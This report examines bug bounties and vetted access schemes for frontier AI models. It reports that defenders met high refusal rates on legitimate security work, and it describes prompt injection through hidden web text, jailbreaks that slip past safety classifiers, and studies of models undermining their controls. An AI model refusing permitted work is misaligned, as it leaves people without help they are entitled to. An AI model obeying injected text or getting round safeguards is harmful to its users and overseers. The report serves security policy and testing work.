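# Bug bounty programmes for frontier AI models: opening access to security researchers, and the limits of such schemes

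## How bug bounties work, and how AI models differ from ordinary software

A bug bounty is an offer by a company or public body to pay outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them under published rules. Some bounties stay open for years, while others run for a week or two. The companies that build large AI models first used bounties to find ordinary security holes, and later to find weaknesses in the models themselves. Bounties suit software that programmers write line by line, and several steps in the process rely on the software being written that way. An AI model's behaviour comes from patterns it learned from training data, and this causes most of the difficulties that bounties for AI models have met.

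### The steps of an ordinary bounty

A company running a bug bounty publishes rules for how outsiders may test and a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets testers probe only the systems in scope and only with their own accounts. Anyone who comes across other people's data must stop, report it at once and delete every copy. In return, OpenAI offers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue or report researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

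A tester who finds a vulnerability writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it. The report describes where the vulnerability is, what harm it could do and which steps trigger it, and often includes a short piece of code as proof.

The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and invalid, and ranking the valid ones. *Report States*, a guide from HackerOne, one of the major bounty platforms, defines the labels. A report begins as "new" and becomes "triaged" once someone has confirmed that the flaw is live and reproducible. Reports that go no further are labelled "duplicate", "informative" (true, but calling for no action), "not applicable" or "spam". The labels also affect the researcher's reputation score. A resolved report adds 7 points, an inapplicable one subtracts 5 and spam subtracts 10. These penalties discourage guessing,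 which matters because someone has to check every report by hand. The company usually checks again. At the software firm GitLab, according to its *HackerOne Process*, staff verify the platform's validation, close duplicates, calculate a severity score and set a date for the repair.

Engineers then fix the code. HackerOne has a "retesting" stage, where the original reporter tries the attack again, and "resolved" means nobody can reproduce it any more. A way round the fix counts as a new report.

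Bug bounty programmes pay more for more serious flaws. Many grade flaws from P1, the most serious, down to P5, and OpenAI pays nothing for P5 findings. When it opened its bounty in April 2023, OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000. A day later, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reported 14 accepted flaws and more than 500 sign-ups. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one payment of $6,500 helped raise the average to $1,287.50.

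Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. Under the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker about the flaw first and publishes after an agreed time. OpenAI's bounty rules require testers to keep details confidential until its security team releases them, which the company aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique flaw, provided the report leads to "a code or configuration change". That condition causes no problems for ordinary software but is awkward for AI models.

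### Disclosure policies and bounty platforms

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules on how to report a flaw and what the company promises in return, which may or may not include payment. In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made such policies compulsory for federal agencies through *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which describes them as "similar to, but distinct from" bug bounties. Each agency must name the systems people may test, explain where to send reports and promise not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith. It may not limit testing to vetted researchers or US citizens, and it can ask reporters to delay publication only for a reasonable, limited time.

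A bounty programme adds payment and gives the organiser more freedom to choose who takes part. CISA says that payment attracts people who would not otherwise look for bugs. Payment may also bring in more poor reports.

AI companies differ widely in whether and how they invite reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 firms that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% of all the firms mentioned AI flaws specifically.

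Many firms that run a bounty programme outsource part of the work to a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The platform hosts the rules and the reporting form, brings a pool of researchers and can do the first round of triage. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, a company analyst explains that the triage team removes duplicates and invalid reports and passes the rest to the client. CISA has a comparable service for federal agencies, which helps them draft the rules, set competitive prices, run background checks on researchers and pay them (CISA, 2024). More than 500 people took part in the service's pilot at the Department of Homeland Security between December 2021 and February 2023. One of them found a flaw that could have let attackers send official messages from the department's email addresses.

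### Four kinds of flaw in an AI product

Some flaws in AI products are conventional security flaws. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to an open-source library that reused connections to a store of user data. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. It had an identifiable cause, and a patch fixed it.

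Prompt injection is a newer kind of attack, in which a third party plants text that makes someone else's AI agent follow the attacker's instructions. An agent is a model that can act for its user by browsing, sending messages or buying things. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarise a restaurant's reviews from a web page that contains white text on a white background telling any AI reader to praise the soup. The person can't see this instruction, but the agent reads it and may follow it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as a form of social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI accepts it may never fully solve the problem for AI browsers.

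In a jailbreak, the user is the one who tricks the model. Developers use safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the two main types: changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse, and external tools. The main external tool is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads prompts and answers and blocks those in forbidden categories. Techzine reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses one to check its models' answers. After each new word, the classifier estimates the probability that the text has moved into a forbidden subject, and it cuts the answer off once that probability passes a threshold.

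A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's example of a trivial one is a prompt that makes the model use rude language. A universal jailbreak is far more serious because the same method works on many or all questions in a forbidden area. To test for one, Anthropic gave invited testers ten forbidden questions and counted a success only when the model answered all ten in detail.

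Lastly, a model can do harm in normal use, even when nobody is attacking it. It may state falsehoods confidently or treat some groups of people worse than others. In a mild and well-known case from 2020, users noticed that Twitter's tool for cropping preview pictures tended to keep white faces in the frame and cut out Black ones.

That tool also led to the first bounty for biased behaviour. Twitter confirmed the bias in its own study, partly withdrew the tool, and then invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August 2021. Entrants received the model and its code, four judges scored the entries, and the winners shared $7,000 (Kucenko, Dennler and He, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025). The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported the further biases they found. The Algorithmic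 Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI, objected that Twitter awarded more points for harms that reached more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for bias against small groups. It also considered the tool low-risk to open up because its failings were already public. Twitter held no second contest, and Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes by late 2024, all based on time-limited contests.

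### Why jailbreaks and biased behaviour fit badly

Piao and colleagues examined which AI flaws companies accept under their published policies. Flaws that companies defined by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope in 91% of cases. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 cases, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations (confident false statements) in 1 of 7. These differences partly reflect companies' judgements about who is harmed. Google, for example, argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas a prompt injection makes the agent act against its user.

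Triage depends on reproducing the flaw. Language models generally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Five of the companies in the study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for rejecting AI reports. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, a triager who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing and closing a valid report, while an attacker who tries it thirty times has a 96% chance of getting through. A company can deal with this by setting a minimum success rate, as OpenAI later did for hijacked agents at 50%. A triager making five attempts would then miss a qualifying attack at most about 3% of the time. However, flaws below the threshold stay outside the scheme, and a patient attacker can still use them.

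Flaws in AI models are also hard to count. HackerOne lets a company mark reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves all of them, and in ordinary software developers can usually tell from the code whether it does. Two jailbreak prompts with quite different wording may exploit one weakness or two, and there is no code to check. A bounty that pays only the first person to find each flaw therefore needs another way to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw.

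A single flaw may also affect several companies' models at once. In ordinary software, shared flaws tend to be in a shared component. When OpenAI found the cause of its leak in March 2023, it sent a patch to the library's maintainers, who could pass it on to everyone else using the library. Models from different laboratories have no such common component, but some attacks work on many of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these "universal flaws". (A "universal jailbreak", by contrast, covers many questions and need not work on more than one model.) Companies do not pass reports on to each other by default, so the finder has to notify each one separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. When a product is built on another firm's model, the finder may not know whose model it is.

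The biggest difficulty is repairing the flaws that researchers find. A model's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers fixed in training, which include no explicit instruction to answer a particular question. The developer can retrain the model or adjust a classifier, but either change may leave a reworded version of the attack working, or block harmless requests. How far this rules out repair is disputed. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

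Biased behaviour has all these problems, and a single instance also proves little. One badly cropped photograph could be chance, and only a comparison over many pictures shows a pattern. Even then, people have to agree that the pattern is wrong. CISA's directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, but in normal use there is no such adversary. Twitter avoided this problem by replacing the usual test of validity with a panel of judges, which can work for a week-long contest but would be hard to keep up in a programme that takes reports every day.

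### OpenAI's exclusion of 2023, and the first answers to it

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", a passage quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and prompts that got the model to write malicious code were out of scope. The content of a model's answers counted only if it had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. OpenAI sent everything else to an unpaid web form, explaining that its researchers could use such reports to improve the model. The company wanted the information but did not want to price and close these reports one at a time, which was reasonable given how bounty programmes handle triage, duplicates and credit.

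Later schemes tried to change how bounties work. In 2024 Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks against a safety system that it had not yet released. This gave testers a definite target and replaced the search for a discrete bug with a yes-or-no test of whether one method could defeat the safeguards across the whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI moved more slowly. In March 2026 it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for hijacked agents and other abuse of its products (OpenAI, 2026). It will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition close to the one it had set three years before. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, and OpenAI accepts them only in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

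## Why researchers ask for wider access, and what the laboratories reply

OpenAI takes jailbreak reports only in occasional private campaigns, so most people who want to look for jailbreaks must do it uninvited. Many researchers want wider access, but they mean two different things by it. Some want to test the AI models for jailbreaks, biased behaviour and other flaws. Others want to use the strongest models to find flaws in other people's software before criminals do.

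Someone testing a model treats a refusal as a result, and needs permission to provoke forbidden answers without losing the account. A security engineer checking a hospital's network wants a model that refuses less, because refusals get in the way of the work. The tester can often use the ordinary public version, but the engineer may need one that is more capable or less guarded. A company can also grant one request and turn down the other. For example, it could give the engineer a permissive model and still ban anyone who publishes a jailbreak.

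### The open letter of March 2024

In July 2023 the leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. By June 2024 few had kept that promise, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In March 2024 the three and other researchers had published an open letter to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Google. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* counted more than 300 signatories soon afterwards, among them academics, journalists and lawyers, and the total later passed 350.

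The open letter's signatories wanted "simple policy changes to protect good faith research" on the companies' models. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes their two requests. The first was a legal safe harbour for people who follow established disclosure rules. The second was "more equitable access", with independent reviewers judging researchers' applications. Independent review would protect rule-abiding testers from suspension and "mitigate the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators". Neither request includes payment or access to models with fewer safeguards.

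*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the letter, makes the fullest case for it. Part of its evidence is a review of seven developers' published policies, which anyone can check. Another part comes from informal conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people the rules had already deterred.

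### Whether the companies have enough testers

Longpre and colleagues argue in that paper that in-house safety teams "may not be sufficiently large or diverse" to represent users around the world. They give no staff numbers, and their evidence is a list of flaws that outsiders found in models already on the market. For example, some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and some customers could remove a model's safety training through the company's customisation service.

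The list shows that the companies either missed these flaws in their own testing or knew of them and released the models anyway. It can't show which, or whether a bigger team of the same kind of people would have done better. The language failures fit the argument best, since a team that works mainly in English may not think to test other languages.

Outside testing has been fairly narrow too. In early 2024 most of it focused on ChatGPT and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and run without risking an account suspension. Klyman and colleagues add that much academic testing comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess. Wider access would make testing more varied only if it reached people outside those groups.

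Access might also need to be deeper. Someone using a chatbot through its public interface can see that it refused but not why. The model's training may have produced the refusal, a separate filter may have caught the question, or the interface may have cut off the answer. Each cause needs a different fix. Researchers therefore often ask to see the model's internal probabilities for each word, or to compare versions with and without safety training. They also want a version that stays fixed while they work, because a company can update its public model halfway through an experiment.

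Company staff have to spend time reading applications, setting up accounts and checking the results. The 2024 paper suggests that companies had a backlog of applications and few people to handle it, which may explain why some applicants never heard back. It proposes letting universities, public bodies or charities choose the testers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Using an intermediary would relieve the company of vetting, but its staff would still have to triage the reports, and more testers would send more of them. The Michigan precedent is little guide to that workload, because those researchers were studying data, not trying to break a product.

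Legal caution may be a bigger obstacle than staff time. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies support legal protection for testers but have cautious legal departments. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

### Who should choose the testers

A company has a commercial interest in what its testers find. Longpre and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest among auditors to show why this matters. They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups, who said companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". The analogy with auditing is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how far AI companies' results are skewed. That was hard to measure in 2024, because no developer had published tests of its safeguards that outsiders could repeat.

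The paper's most direct evidence is the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him after he had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The case shows that a company can shut out a critic, but not how often companies do so.

The conflict remains if the company chooses which outsiders to invite. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked safety researchers to apply for early use of its next models, and it closed applications on 10 January 2025. Those it accepted could design new tests or build controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities. But the offer covered only one round of models, and a company can stop making such offers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the two firms would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models.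 It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute later tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, as it reported in December 2026. Even a government body, then, depended on each company's willingness to provide access to each new model.

The companies keep control because attackers can pose as researchers. Both may type the same prompts, and the rules against jailbreaking are meant to deter the attackers. The letter's organisers acknowledge this difficulty in their launch post, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and propose judging people by what they do. Protection would cover only those who obey the law and the disclosure rules, so an attacker would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

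That works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at conduct after the event. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious user during the conversation and can't take back a dangerous answer. The organisers accept that some exemptions may need independent review in advance, which would bring back prior approval but take the decision away from the companies. For research on bias or copyright this seems enough, since an impostor would gain little. The companies have much stronger grounds for worry where one full answer could help someone make a weapon.

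### Secrecy, and the pilots of 2026

Outsiders invited by a company to test its model may have to keep their findings confidential. A confidential report can help the company fix the model, but it does not let the public judge whether the company did so. Each contract sets how much testers may disclose, and several of these arrangements became public in late 2026.

During the summer, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic acted first, giving employee-level access in October to METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities.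 OpenAI followed on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Two of the groups, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their terms. Apollo would send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential OpenAI's agreement that Apollo could explain the limits of its work in public. Transluce accepted a shorter pilot of six weeks at OpenAI's offices, to check the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what the group expected to publish.

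Evaluators can therefore negotiate over secrecy, but they had less success with the scope of their access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

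By early December Apollo itself was complaining. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any firm conclusion. Outsiders can't tell from these exchanges who is right about the terms, but under a stricter contract they might never have heard about the disagreement.

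Companies also have a safety reason for secrecy, because some findings are dangerous to publish. Anyone who reads a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons can use it. Deep access also lets outsiders see unreleased models and trade secrets. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes a secure on-site environment and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the security risks and still recommends that they should not hold up safety-critical work.

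The researchers' usual answer is coordinated disclosure, with details kept confidential for about 90 days. Klyman and colleagues go further and write that safety testing brings no additional safety risks. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws even if researchers don't look for them, and that "security through obscurity has long been disproven". NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* similarly argues that open-source software showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on, so it has a commercial interest in the models' spread.

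Both arguments borrow from software security, but the comparison holds only in part. Publishing a software flaw is fairly safe because the maker has normally had time to patch it. A developer may have no dependable patch for a jailbreak, and the proof that it works may contain the instructions that the safeguards were meant to withhold. The case for publishing jailbreaks also depends on how often attackers find the same ones independently, and Klyman and colleagues give no figures for that. If attackers find most of them, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed, but if they find few, publishing would give them new methods.

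### Flaws that several companies share

Flaws that affect several companies' models strengthen the case for outside testing, since a tester at one laboratory may find such a flaw and never tell rival laboratories. The FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues found that companies rarely share flaw reports with each other, and the team suggests that competition gives developers a reason to withhold them. Researchers had asked the team where to report flaws of this kind.

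The survey is good evidence that flaw reports sent to one company don't reach others, because the team examined the reporting forms directly and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is weaker evidence on how often a flaw in one model also affects others, because the team studied reporting systems and did not test attacks on a range of models. Companies may also use different classifiers, so an attack that gets past one product's training may still be blocked by another's filters.

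Even a high rate of shared flaws would not by itself justify letting in more testers, because the laboratories could exchange reports among themselves. Outsiders help because they can try the same attack on several products and have no commercial reason to keep a finding from a laboratory's rivals.

Sharing reports is risky because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The FLARE-AI team accepts this, so by default its system keeps no copy of a report, and the tester decides who receives it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre all worked on FLARE-AI, and its cautious design is slightly at odds with their earlier claim that testing adds no risk. Testing a model is different from circulating the results, but a tester who wants a flaw repaired usually has to do both.

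### Strong models as tools for defenders

OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, dealt with the other kind of access. Welch (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies backed it. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later put the number of backers besides OpenAI at more than 150, including Google, large banks and security firms such as CrowdStrike.

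The signatories expect attacks that use AI to become far more common within months, as models around the world improve. Hospitals and water companies still run software with old, unrepaired flaws, and their security teams are often short of money. AI can help those teams find and fix the flaws, so the signatories want defenders to have it while they can still get ahead of attackers. They ask AI companies for "responsible model access", along with money, training and practical help, especially for poorly funded operators of essential services. They also want governments to help trusted access programmes grow faster.

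The letter sets no date for its recommendations, does not define "responsible" and does not ask for access to models before their public release. It offers no protection to people who test AI models. The leading laboratories signed it, so it is hardly a demand from outsiders. OpenAI had already introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for security work, and two weeks before the letter it announced a wider partner programme in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI models or security services, so they stand to gain from the spending they recommend. Their warning may still be right, but the letter gives no figures to support it.

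Defenders complain about the existing limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In July, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described security researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. If many are doing so, the restrictions also make misuse harder for the laboratories to detect, because a company can monitor a model on its own servers but not one that people run on their own machines. Both reports describe a trend without measuring it.

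OpenAI is cautious because, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience*, attack and defence often depend on the same knowledge and techniques. Someone who poses as a defender may therefore get a tool for breaking into other people's systems. This is more serious than posing as a tester of the public model, which gets an impostor permission to attack a product that everyone can already use. Judging conduct afterwards, as the 2024 letter's organisers proposed, would be too late to prevent a break-in.

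OpenAI's answer is to vet people before giving them wider access. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that defenders should have broad access to advanced cyber abilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. It has also said that vetting needs other safeguards alongside it. Its partner programme puts the models into security firms' products and services, so a hospital, for example, can benefit without applying to OpenAI. This resembles the delegation that researchers proposed in 2024, except that the intermediaries are companies with a commercial interest.

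Comparisons with software security are stronger here, because defenders look for ordinary software flaws, which the maker can patch before anyone publishes the details. The signatories ask AI companies to invest in this, through "authorized testing, private disclosure, and verified fixes".

The laboratories do not have the final say over who gets these models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said this kind of government approval should not become "the long-term default".

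## Who is let in, and how misuse is limited

An AI company normally decides who may test its models or use a less guarded version, and it asks for more proof of identity and purpose as the access becomes more dangerous. Anyone can send a report to a public bounty. At the other extreme, a company may hire a single security firm to attack its systems. In June 2026, the US government took the unusual step of approving individual customers itself.

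### Public programmes and confidential campaigns

OpenAI invites anyone acting in good faith to report security flaws through its bug bounty, and its newer Safety Bug Bounty is also public. Testers who submit a report and agree to follow the rules have legal protection and may get a reward, but they get no special version of the model.

Testers use ordinary accounts, so OpenAI has little reason to check who they are. The rules are meant to stop actions such as reading other customers' data or publishing a flaw before OpenAI has fixed it.

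For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a company may run a private campaign and ask testers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Testers give up their anonymity and some of their freedom to publish in exchange for permission to attempt jailbreaks that would otherwise break the company's rules, often on a model that the public can already use. These conditions mainly protect the results. A universal jailbreak for questions about weapons would be valuable to an attacker, and a leak is easier to trace when the company knows everyone who took part. But an agreement can't force testers to report everything they find, and it doesn't bind people who look for the same jailbreak from an ordinary account.

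### Invitation only

In an invitation-only scheme, the company starts with organisations it already knows. The largest example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

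Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the partners to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, and they were to share what they learned as far as they could.

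Choosing well-known organisations makes it hard for an impostor to get in, but it also leaves out anyone the company overlooks. The first partners were mostly very large firms. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new members included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic said it could not release such a model to everyone without much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, nor had any other developer. The safeguards would have to block attacks without blocking defensive work that looks like them.

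Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several early versions of its safety classifiers to attack. They found a range of vulnerabilities, some before release and some after. Because they were testing the safeguards themselves, the main risk was that someone would leak the safeguards' weaknesses, whereas the main risk with Glasswing, whose members were using a model to test other software, was that someone would use the model to break in.

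### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

Vetted access means giving a model with fewer safeguards only to people or firms whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) pointed out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has stolen the code. Because the wording is the same in both cases, OpenAI decided to look at who was asking.

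Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. Everyone still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the company still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, very few users should need the scheme once the company has adjusted its filters.

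By April, some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that its models refused legitimate work, and the company introduced a more permissive model. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still limited the first release to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Any company that restricts access has to choose between applicants, even if it intends to admit more later.

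In August, OpenAI divided its vetted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. This tier removes the external filters from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work like analysing malware and checking that a patch works. The models still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less. Applicants to either tier must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

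OpenAI measured how much the tiers change the models' behaviour. Its staff compiled an internal set of requests for advanced techniques, such as linking several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. They counted how often each model completed a request.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
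| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters changed the result by only half a percentage point. The model's refusal training alone blocked nearly all of these requests. Blue may still be a large improvement for everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover.

One of the requests, which OpenAI published as an example, was for a tool to get round the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. An intruder could use such a tool to steal data, but a security tester might also need it to show a client what is at risk.

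The figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models and did not state how many requests it used or how it graded the answers. The gap between 2% and 95% is wide enough that moderate grading errors would not change the conclusion. But the test measured whether the models answered, not whether the answers worked. OpenAI's separate tests of skill gave mixed results. In one, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. In a harder one, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard step limit. It was also better at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.

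OpenAI has since tightened the conditions as its models have improved. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, it accepted individual applications only for Blue, although a few individuals had Red access as an exception. Blue still lowered the refusal rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation had Red. An independent researcher with Blue could therefore use the newest models only with the standard safeguards.

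When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, on 5 November, it limited access to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). Even organisations with Red access need separate approval and extra security checks to use it, though OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

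### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the Mythos models, while the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier.

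| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
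| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

The merger changed what the vetting is for. In April, vetting controlled who could use the most powerful model at all. Since October, an individual bug bounty hunter who passes the checks for Defense Access can use a Mythos model, and the tier determines which tasks the model will help with. This gives many more defenders access, but it also means that Anthropic relies on its safeguards to distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. In June, the company described making safeguards that precise as a major challenge.

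Applicants must provide more evidence for higher tiers of access. According to Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals submit a description of their work and an official photo ID, and may also have to provide a live selfie. Organisations submit their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also confirm that they run background checks on staff, control the devices they use and restrict outgoing network connections.

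Companies that want Red Team Access for their in-house testers must show they have a security programme. One accepted proof is a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. A specialist testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Smaller firms without these need at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government.

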